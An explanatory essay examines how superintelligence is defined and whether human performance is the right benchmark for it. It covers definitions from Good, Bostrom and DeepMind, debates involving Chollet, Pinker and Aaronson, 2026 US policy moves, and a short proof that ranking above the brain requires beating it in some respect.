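# The human brain as the benchmark for superintelligence

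## How superintelligence is defined and what a benchmark is

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of humans. The word could apply to an enhanced person or a very well organised group, but most people who use it mean a machine. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually seen as the milestone before ASI, is a system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Both terms are defined by comparison with people, which is why the human brain is the usual benchmark. Writers on the subject often add that no better benchmark exists.

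If "superintelligent" means "above human", we can ask whether such a system must beat the brain at something, and how anyone could measure it once no human performs better. The answers depend a good deal on the meanings of "superintelligence", "brain" and "benchmark", which people use loosely.

### The main definitions

The earliest definition that writers still commonly quote comes from a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His definition is broader than this argument requires, since a machine that surpassed people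 only at designing machines would be enough.

Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. It could be, for example, a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, although both can do things that no individual can. He argues that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

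Bostrom reworded his definition of superintelligence at least twice. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay on what might change everything, Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same name has the version that people now cite most, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition uses "humans" as the comparison instead of "the best human brains".

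In 2023, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead proposed five levels of performance. The lowest is roughly that of an unskilled person, the next three are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest is "superhuman". The paper defines superintelligence as a general system that reaches the highest level. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes that level as "outperforming 100% of skilled humans".

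Campaigners still use the older kind of definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hundreds of public figures signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers.

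| Definition | Whom the system must exceed | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom, 2009 | The best human brains | Every significant cognitive domain | Vastly |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, with no group named | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
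| Morris and colleagues, top level | All skilled humans | A broad range of non-physical tasks | Any margin |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |

The definitions in the table are worded similarly but differ in how much they demand. Good's requires a machine to far surpass any person at all intellectual activities, so on each activity it must far surpass whoever is best at it. The bar is therefore the best-human record, a list of the best human performance at each activity, such as the chess champion's chess and the top mathematician's mathematics. No single person holds all of it. In symbols, let M(*t*) be the machine's score on task *t* and H(*t*) the highest score any person has reached on it. Good requires M(*t*) to be far above H(*t*) for every *t*. Bostrom's "best human brains" allows an easier reading, on which one picks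 a few outstanding people and compares the machine with those same people in every field, including the many in which they are unexceptional. His 2014 wording is easier still to satisfy, since a machine could greatly exceed ordinary people in every field and still lose to specialists.

The wording about tasks matters just as much. If a definition says "all" tasks, a single exception disqualifies a machine, even if it outperforms everyone at everything else. "Practically every" field allows for exceptions, but then someone has to list the fields and count them, and no agreed list exists. Some of Bostrom's own examples would be hard to count. For instance, there is no standard test of general wisdom.

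The phrase "of interest" also limits which tasks count. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, likewise restricts the tasks to those "of human interest and activity". These definitions therefore use human performance as the standard and human interests to select the tasks. A machine that could echolocate as well as a bat would outperform every human at that task, but would probably be no closer to counting as superintelligent.

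The margin is the hardest of the three to define. A ranking is enough to show whether a machine is smarter than the best humans, but showing whether it is *much* smarter requires a unit for measuring the size of its lead. Neither Good nor Bostrom supplies one with his definition. Morris and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the margin out. Their top level requires only that the system do better than everybody, so a percentile is enough. As a result, a system barely ahead of the best human falls on the same level as one enormously ahead.

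Genewein and colleagues ask which tasks and types of intelligence a superintelligence must be superior in, and compared with which humans, but they leave detailed answers outside their scope. They consider this acceptable because they picture intelligence as a continuum, an idea inspired by a mathematical measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In this picture, the exact position of a threshold matters less than a large distance between AGI and ASI. That seems reasonable for mapping possible routes from AGI to ASI, but it is not much use to someone who has to decide whether a particular system is superintelligent.

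### Definitions in law and government

Legislators need a ban on superintelligence to work before superintelligence exists. This is a problem for any definition that compares AI with humans, because the comparison can't be made until there is a system to test. One solution is to name warning signs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in 2026, would halt work towards superintelligence beyond human control until a new cabinet-level department could oversee and test it. The bill lists precursors, including recursive self-improvement (an AI system repeatedly improving itself), which an inspector could look for without testing any people for comparison.

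The White House uses the word differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), "inaugurates the era of super intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". But the order creates no new category of machine. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that for now the new term means whatever "artificial intelligence" means in federal statute. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. It does not compare these systems with humans or require them to exceed human performance by any margin, so a program that recommends films qualifies.

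On the same day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord does not seem to define "super intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length, and Arnold & Porter summarise all four of its layers of controls and audits, but neither account contains a definition. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", which in the industry usually means the most capable models of the day. If that is the test, it compares models with other machines, not with humans.

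This may change, because the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that only Congress could enact the result. The term may also spread beyond government. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump claims that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court. Regardless of the outcome, a US official who writes "super intelligence" after September 2026 is not necessarily claiming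 that any machine has surpassed human intelligence.

### Three things called "the brain"

By "the best human brains", Bostrom means what people can do with their brains, but much of the same 1998 paper is about the organ itself. He assumes about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, and about 100 signals a second per synapse at 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He also reports an estimate of 10¹⁴ by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked from the retina. These figures describe the brain as a physical device, and a computer could exceed the higher one and still be very bad at conversation. Bostrom adds that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware.

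How well a person performs a task depends on their brain, but also on schooling, practice, sleep and access to tools such as a pencil. Researchers measure this kind of performance when they report a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on a stated test, usually averaged over the group. The definitions in the table all concern what people can do, whether the author wrote "brains", "humans" or "any man".

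People also use "the human brain" to mean the achievements of humanity. In 2009, Bostrom credited the ingenuity of our brains with humanity's dominant position on Earth and observed that every invention and theory has had to pass through the human intellect. This is true of brains collectively, but no single brain produced vaccines, contract law or the power grid, and most of the people who contributed to them never met. Bostrom excluded groups from the category of superintelligence in 1998, when he refused to call the scientific community one. That doesn't settle whether groups can be the benchmark, and Genewein and colleagues do use them that way, by asking that an ASI outperform large collectives of experts.

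These senses are easy to confuse. In a 1997 definition of AGI that METR quotes, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that are usable in almost any industrial or military operation where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The first condition compares a system with the brain as an organ, while the second compares it with a person's performance, and a system could meet either without the other.

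Whether a superintelligence must beat the brain therefore depends on what "the brain" means. A superintelligence must outperform individual people, but this is true by definition, since every definition in the table requires it, and so it adds nothing to what we know about machines. It does not have to beat the brain as a physical organ. Bostrom leaves the implementation open, so a system that used a power station's whole output to do a brain's work would still qualify under his wording if its answers were good enough. It has to outdo humanity's joint achievements only under a definition that sets the bar as high as Genewein and colleagues do.

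### Three things called a benchmark

In AI research, a benchmark is usually a test consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Someone who calls the brain "the benchmark for superintelligence" means a reference performer, the person, group or machine whose performance sets the level to exceed. Sometimes the word means a scale, the units in which results are reported.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, combines a reference performer, a test and a scale. The reference performer is "a well-educated adult", whose versatility and proficiency an AGI must match or exceed. The test is adapted from the batteries that psychologists give to people. It covers ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of how human mental abilities group together. The scale is a percentage, with each domain worth a tenth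 of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, though later models may score differently. Long-term memory storage was among the worst gaps.

If a later system reaches 100 per cent, comparing it with the adult will not show how far ahead it is. The scale will not show this either, because its ten parts are worth a tenth each and no higher score is possible. The test can still separate strong systems from stronger ones if it contains questions that well-educated adults cannot answer, though someone would have to devise a new way of adding up the marks. Otherwise, every strong system will get everything right and receive the same score.

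A machine that is "beyond the benchmark" may have outperformed the person it was compared with, answered every question correctly or exceeded the highest score the scale can record, and these do not have to happen together. For example, a machine can beat the world champion at a game that still has plenty of room for better play. It can also answer every question on a test without beating the best people, who would have got them all right too. The remedy depends on which of these has happened, and harder questions will not help much if nobody knows how to score them.

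### A placing and a time

Scales can be relative or absolute. If a runner finishes first in 12.4 seconds, her placing is a relative measure because it compares her with the others in the race. Her time is an absolute measure because its unit is fixed without reference to how any population performs. If an Olympic finalist joined the race and beat her, she would drop to second with the same time. If she ran 11.9 seconds against the original field, her time would improve but she would still place first.

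Defining superintelligence relative to human performance is difficult because human performance changes. Bostrom remarks that human brain power is not a fixed constant like the speed of light or the mass of the electron. Better nutrition and education can raise it, drugs might too, and notepads and spreadsheets extend what people can do with the brains they have. Genewein and colleagues concede that their own definitions are relative to human performance and that the human threshold moves as technology improves. If people may use any tool they can build, they could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, so no machine could ever count as superior to them. Genewein and colleagues respond by fixing the date of the technology that the humans in the comparison may use. This works, but the threshold then depends on the date they choose.

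A ranking cannot measure further improvement once a system reaches first place. Percentiles of skilled adults have the same limit, because a system that outperforms 100 per cent of them cannot score any higher. Some relative measures have more room, such as a chess rating, which can keep rising as long as there are strong enough opponents, including other machines.

An absolute scale of intelligence could measure systems that outperform every human, but the human level would have to be marked on it before anything could be called superintelligent, because "super" is a comparison. Similarly, a time of 12.4 seconds means little to someone who does not know how fast people run. Once the human level was marked, the scale could measure higher levels without further reference to people, and "far surpass" and "much smarter" would have a definite meaning. Absolute units already exist for some narrow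 tasks. For example, the error in a predicted protein structure is measured in ångströms, whether a chemist or a computer made the prediction. Researchers have no agreed unit for ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, which is what the definitions of superintelligence are about.

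## The argument that the human brain is the best available benchmark

Without an agreed unit of general ability, anyone who wants to call a system superintelligent has to compare it with something else, and nearly everyone chooses the human brain. The usual justification is that we have nothing better. No single author seems to have written this justification out in full, but pieces of it are common, and together they make an argument with five steps:

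1. To call a system superintelligent is to rank it above a reference.
2. The reference must be something whose general ability we know.
3. The human brain is the most generally capable thing of that kind.
4. So the human brain is the best benchmark available.
5. To rank above the brain, a system must exceed it in at least one respect.

"The brain" here means what people can do with their brains, and "benchmark" means a reference performer. The fifth step does not depend on the fourth. It is a claim about what it takes to rank above anything, so it would hold even if the brain were a poor benchmark.

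### Whether "super" needs a reference

The first step looks almost true by definition, because "super" means "above". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human abilities, notes that explanations of superintelligence typically start from general human intelligence and treat the "super" kind as "more of the same". The new official American usage is an exception. *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that NIST, the US standards agency, revised the day after the president's order of September 2026, uses the term to name a field in which the agency does research and testing and develops guidelines. A field does not rank above or below anything, so the argument does not apply to this sense.

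An absolute scale of intelligence is a more serious challenge. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter point out that tests designed for people are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm, so they propose a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines. With such a measure, one could define a superintelligence as anything that scores above, say, 0.8, without mentioning people.

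But somebody would have to choose the 0.8. Suppose they chose it for mathematical convenience, and an average ten-year-old then scored 0.9. Nobody would conclude that ten-year-olds are superintelligent. They would raise the threshold, which means that where "super" begins depended on how humans score all along.

People who design scales for AI use humans as a benchmark. Genewein and colleagues, who picture intelligence as a continuum, place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and ASI far above it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) grades systems with a set of formulas, but its superintelligence level still requires a system to outperform teams of human experts on every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin.

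However, a reference need not be something that performs the same task. A supersonic aircraft is defined by comparison with the speed of sound, which is a physical quantity, rather than with other aircraft. A physical or mathematical limit could perhaps serve as a reference for intelligence. The first step therefore holds, but it does not establish the brain as the benchmark without the later steps.

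### How well we know what people can do

The second step requires a benchmark whose performance we know, because we would learn nothing about a machine by ranking it above something unknown, such as the inhabitants of another planet. We don't need to know how the benchmark works. Nobody can explain in detail how a grandmaster's brain finds a good move, but we can judge how good the moves are from thousands of recorded games.

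People are by far the best-documented performers across a wide range of tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) goes further and treats human intelligence, in individuals and in civilisations, as the only instance of general intelligence anyone can study.

The documentation has a large gap, though, because people chose the tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, since including others would be pointless. People can be surprisingly bad at unfamiliar tasks. In experiments Chollet cites, people quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest point next. People are also excellent at packing shapes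 in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person tends to do well at running, swimming and basketball, so scores in these would correlate, as scores on different intelligence tests do. That doesn't mean a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. The human body is general only within a tiny range of environments, and Chollet thinks the same is true of the mind. If he is right, we know the brain's ability well on the things people do, but rather poorly on other things. The second step of the argument should therefore be limited to "general ability over the tasks people care about". This weakens the argument only a little, because several definitions of superintelligence already have a similar restriction.

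### The brain's rivals

Besides the human brain, there are at least four candidates for the most generally capable thing we know: other animals, evolution, scientific institutions and today's AI systems.

Some animals do things that no person can. Chollet mentions the octopus, whose camouflage is complex and highly adaptable, but which people don't perceive as intelligent because they can't relate to it. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, sees the animal kingdom as a reminder that there is no "gold standard of intelligence". He regards intelligence as a collection of behavioural features, so different species can lead on different features. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are best at everything, but the argument only requires them to be the most broadly capable. People learn linear algebra and the piano, which played no part in their evolution, and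 no other animal has nearly that range. An octopus would also be an uninformative benchmark, because a machine could surpass every octopus and still be far from anyone's idea of superintelligence.

Evolution has some claim to be the benchmark. It has produced extraordinary designs, including the brain, and Chollet lists it among the processes that fit broadly accepted definitions of intelligence, which usually mention achieving goals in a wide range of environments, although hardly anyone calls it intelligent. But evolution can't be tested on tasks such as translating a page or proving a theorem, and its designs take many generations to appear. Chollet also describes it as a very narrow channel for information, through which genes acquire only what affects survival and stays stable for a long time. Evolution might be a reasonable benchmark for designing organisms, but this is only a small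 part of what the definitions of superintelligence cover.

Scientific institutions are the strongest rival to the individual brain as a benchmark. Bakshi draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people learn from one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations, which makes the "collective brain", rather than the individual mind, the unit of adaptive intelligence. Chollet accepts that pooling people over time or giving them tools makes them more general, but only incrementally. Genewein and colleagues quantify a benchmark of this kind by requiring ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster.

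If capability were all that mattered, a research field would be a better benchmark than a single brain, and the third step would be false. But we know much less about what a research field can do. Nobody has set tens of thousands of experts to work for a decade on one test problem, let alone a few hundred, so we would have to guess their score from history. Institutions also consist of people and their tools, so using one as the benchmark would still be a comparison with humans, just with more of them.

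Today's AI systems already outperform every human at some tasks. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls AI capabilities "spiky". He considers AI already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics, where OpenAI's models recently solved several problems that had been open for decades, but thinks it can still fall short in aspects of common sense. Genewein and colleagues agree that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), people tend to see AI systems that beat humans on particular tests as specialists, and humans and animals as generalists. "Specialist" describes a chess engine better than a current chatbot, which can translate, write programs and discuss tax law in the same conversation, so this attitude may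 not last much longer.

An AI system has one advantage over a person as a benchmark, because a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model and run it on new tests years later. The Kardashev-style scale allows the best automated systems to replace human experts as the benchmark. This already makes sense in chess, where every strong program beats the world champion. For general ability, the unevenness of AI's abilities is a problem, because a new system could rank above today's AI by improving where AI is already strong and still fail at things most people find easy. If AI systems become at least as good as people at nearly everything, this objection will disappear and a machine will probably be the better benchmark. The third step of the argument is therefore a claim about current AI systems and may not hold for later ones.

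One could also object that the brain is not general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accuse others of defining generality in human terms and then citing humans as the best example of it. Their favourite case is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

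Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this argument. They claim that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Their reply seems stronger, since a benchmark has to perform under real conditions. But the third step still holds, because it requires only that the brain be more general than its rivals, which can be true even if the brain handles few of the possible problems.

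### Chollet's case for a human benchmark

Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised, but he makes a careful case for measuring AI against it. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. One method can be better than another only over some selection of problems. Researchers therefore have to choose a range of tasks, which Chollet calls a scope, before they can measure intelligence. He argues that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can currently assess in a meaningful way, so a human frame of reference is necessary and researchers should benchmark progress "specifically against human intelligence". He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence may be possible and valuable, and he sees no reason to assume that human efficiency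 is an upper bound.

Chollet wants to compare how efficiently systems acquire skills, not the skills themselves, because developers can make a system skilled by training it on enough data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably defeated it. Chollet therefore wants tests to control for how much a system knew at the start, how much it practiced and how unfamiliar the tasks were. For a fair comparison with humans, the machine should start with roughly the knowledge people are born with, such as basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) condenses the idea into a ratio, the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience,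 knowledge and built-in structure the learner needed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Chollet's human reference as an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, and notes that the standard is how little data that person needs, not the highest score anyone could reach. This makes it hard for a developer to beat this benchmark by adding training data. However, the puzzles in Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, may measure an aptitude for that sort of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

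A larger problem is that Chollet uses humans both to select the tasks and to set the standard for the results, but argues mainly for the first. The theorem shows that we have to select some tasks, and it is reasonable to select ones that matter to people, but it does not show that we have to compare the machine's results with people's. Biologists care about the structures of proteins, for example, but they can measure the error of a predicted structure in ångströms without a human score. The theorem also assumes that all tasks have equal weight, so it does not refute Legg and Hutter, whose measure covers all computable tasks but gives more weight to the simpler ones.

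The best reply on Chollet's behalf is probably that general ability covers many tasks whose scores have incompatible units. An error in ångströms and a chess rating have no meaningful average, but "better than the best chemist" and "better than the best player" can at least be counted together. Human results therefore provide a common reference that the tasks themselves lack.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

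Goldfeder and colleagues think AI researchers should stop aiming for generality, and they reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against humans. They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns rather than by a checklist of skills, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

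Critics of this benchmark accept that human performance can be a useful reference early in development, but argue that it has little to do with how a system surpasses the human level. Programs that learn by playing against themselves, or by exploring a simulation on a large scale, can overtake people without imitating them. Researchers who focus too much on "human-level" scores may pursue the wrong goal and test only the tasks that humans happen to do.

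The definition still depends on humans, however. It contains the words "exceed humans", so humans set the level at which adaptation counts as success. It also covers only useful tasks, a restriction Goldfeder and colleagues need to exclude an infinite number of pointless ones. They leave "utility" undefined, but the possible meanings they mention, economic value and societal agreement, both depend on people.

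Speed can't replace a standard of performance either. To measure how long a system takes to learn Portuguese, someone must first decide how good its Portuguese has to be. They also have to control for what the system knew beforehand, as Chollet does, since a model that had already trained on Portuguese would appear to learn it instantly.

A defender of the proposal could answer that human performance only sets the level a system must reach, while the measurement is how many hours the system takes to learn to reach it. If two systems both learn to outperform every human translator, one in a day and the other in a month, a comparison with humans gives a tie, but learning time separates them. Learning time has an advantage over percentiles of people because it would still distinguish systems long after all of them had passed the human level. It could also be measured on tasks that no human can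 do, where there is no human score, if someone set the standard another way.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. This objection applies to Chollet as much as to Goldfeder and colleagues. It would be strange to say that a system wasn't superintelligent because it had already mastered almost everything and had little left to learn.

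### Pinker's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted a debate on his blog with the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether bigger AI models would lead to general intelligence (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson, 2022). In his opening essay, Pinker calls human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems", and Aaronson takes the other side.

Pinker defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Natural selection gave people many, often conflicting goals, such as comfort, status and the well-being of loved ones. Pinker sees no reason for an engineer to copy this mixture when they could build the best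 possible translator or driverless car. He also considers "smarter than humans in every way" circular, because it leaves "smarter" unexplained.

When Pinker asks why anyone would want to *emulate* human intelligence, he treats the benchmark as something to copy, but one can compare a machine with a person without wanting to build an artificial person. His claim that there are many intelligences is a stronger objection. If there is no general ability, then nothing can have the most of it, and the third step fails along with the second.

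Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he gives the example of a machine that thinks exactly what Albert Einstein would think, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and suggests that these machines would soon be the dominant intellectual force on Earth, which he thinks would be enough to call them superintelligent.

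Pinker replied that Einstein was unremarkable in many areas, including world politics, and that getting his opinions in seconds would not improve them. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments take time however fast the theorist thinks. Aaronson answered that his machine has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among theories as well as the extra speed. This addresses the objection about searching but not the one about experiments.

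The two returned to the subject a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which concerns whether the scale of human intelligence extends upwards. Pinker accepts that scores on different IQ subtests are correlated in humans, but he compares the resulting general factor to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension, but nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating. If very high scores on IQ subtests were enough for superintelligence, he says, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. Aaronson asks him to imagine instead a being whose understanding and insight exceed von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's.

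Human examples let people with very different theories of intelligence discuss the same imaginary machine, and this may be the best practical reason to keep humans as the benchmark. Aaronson, for instance, has no definition, but he can still explain what he means by naming two people and imagining a machine as far above the second as the second is above the first. Pinker is right, though, that extrapolating from an average person through von Neumann is not guaranteed to lead to anything in particular.

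### The best benchmark and the nature of intelligence

Most of these objections are stronger against the claim that intelligence *consists in* human intelligence than against the claim that human intelligence is the best benchmark we have. The history of horsepower illustrates the difference. Engineers once rated steam engines against horses, which was useful because many buyers already knew what a horse could do. Nobody inferred that an engine had to work like a horse or could never be stronger than one. Engineers later defined the unit as a fixed number of watts (about 746 for mechanical horsepower), so they could rate engines without referring to horses.

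Nobody has found a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on humans, and it is harder to separate human peculiarities from general requirements when humans are the only example. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* attributes much of the trouble with defining intelligence to this problem. To avoid treating the human case as a definition, Bakshi proposes asking whether *any* general intelligence would need each candidate property or whether humans merely happen to have it. That is the right question, but a single example provides very little evidence for answering it.

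A benchmark can avoid the problem, because we can compare a machine's answers with a person's without knowing which features of the brain produced the person's. Read this way, the fourth step is only that humans are, for now, the best reference among the performers we can test on tasks people care about. This does not imply that AI should work like a brain or that a brain is close to the best possible performance.

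### Why a higher score means beating the brain somewhere

The fifth step has a short proof. Suppose we list all the respects in which a machine and a brain can differ, numbered 1 to *n*. Let *b*ᵢ be the brain's score in respect *i* and *m*ᵢ the machine's, with higher scores being better. Let *F* be any rule that combines the scores into an overall score that never falls when one of them rises.

Now suppose the machine is no better than the brain in any respect, so *m*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*. Raising the machine's scores one at a time to match the brain's never lowers the total, so *F*(*m*) ≤ *F*(*b*), and the machine does not rank above the brain. Therefore, if *F*(*m*) > *F*(*b*), then *m*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one *i*.

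The proof works for sums, weighted averages and many other rules, so nobody has to agree on the weights. If a brain scores 6 for reasoning and 8 for memory, a machine that scores 5 and 8 can't rank higher under any weighting. A machine that scores 7 and 3 ranks higher only if reasoning gets more than five-sixths of the weight. The proof isn't specific to the human brain, since a machine that ranks above a hamster must likewise beat the hamster at something.

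The argument assumes that the list of respects is complete. If the list covered only the quality of answers, Aaronson's fast Einstein would tie with the original in every respect, but most people would rank it higher. Adding speed to the list solves this. The list must also include abilities that exist only in combination. Turner, for example, worries less about individual skills than about whether AI will acquire the *combination* needed to operate strategically and independently. But if people can add a respect whenever a machine seems better overall, the fifth step becomes trivial, because they will always find one. How informative the step is therefore depends on what counts as a separate respect.

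The reference must also stay fixed. Suppose one person scores 9 in mathematics and 2 in law, and another scores 2 in mathematics and 9 in law. A machine that scores 8 in both has a higher average than either of them. It beats the mathematician at law and the lawyer at mathematics, as the proof requires, but it falls short of the best human score of 9 in each subject. A machine could therefore have a higher average than every individual person without exceeding the best human score in any subject. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar case, saying that a system at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence between AGI and their own ASI.

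The condition that the total never falls when a component rises may have exceptions. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that humans benefit from communicating slowly. Because people can take in and pass on far less information than their brains process, they have to form deep internal models and abstractions, which a machine with faster connections might never develop. On this view, more bandwidth could make a system less capable overall. The remedy is to list results, such as how well a system explains or predicts, instead of resources such as bandwidth.

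Some published scoring rules break the condition as well. The Kardashev-style scale scores each family of tasks by dividing a system's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, with a suggested minimum of 2 for counting the family as superhuman. Suppose a family contains three tasks and the system leads by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The score is about 31 because the leads, though small, are consistent. If the lead on the third task grows to 0.90, the average lead more than triples, but the leads are now so uneven that the score drops to about 1.4 and the family no longer counts as superhuman. The fifth step still holds for this rule, but for the simpler reason that a positive average requires a lead on at least one task.

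Beating the brain in one respect is necessary for superintelligence but far from sufficient. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any single person for at least a decade, and that Excel solves complex financial equations instantly, yet nobody calls the search engine an AGI. Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, mocks a report that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain", arguing that anything can be more powerful than anything else if the specifics don't matter.

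At the other extreme, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". An AI that surpassed humans in all but one way would not meet his definition, whereas a pocket calculator already satisfies the fifth step. Most other definitions fall between these two, and how close a system comes to meeting them depends on what counts as one respect and what as several.

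## What counts as a respect in which the brain is beaten

A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but nobody calls it superintelligent. Beating the brain in "some respect" is therefore too weak a test of superintelligence, although anything that ranks above the brain overall must pass it.

"Every respect" is too strong, because some tasks favour people by their nature. A woman will probably always be the best authority on what she was daydreaming about this morning. If the task is to make exactly the mistakes that people make, a machine can at best tie with them. A machine that outperformed us at everything else should still count as superintelligent.

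Most definitions require only that the brain be beaten in "virtually all" or "practically every" respect, so applying them means counting respects, and the count depends on how the respects are divided. Suppose a list of ten mental abilities includes arithmetic, and a calculator beats the brain at that one alone, or 10 per cent of the list. If the list instead has separate entries for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, the same calculator wins on five of fourteen, or 36 per cent.

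### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, which differ in what they do better than a brain. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, compares them to a baker who bakes a cake faster, one who bakes more cakes and one who bakes better cakes.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It exceeds the brain in speed, but its answers may be no better than a person's.

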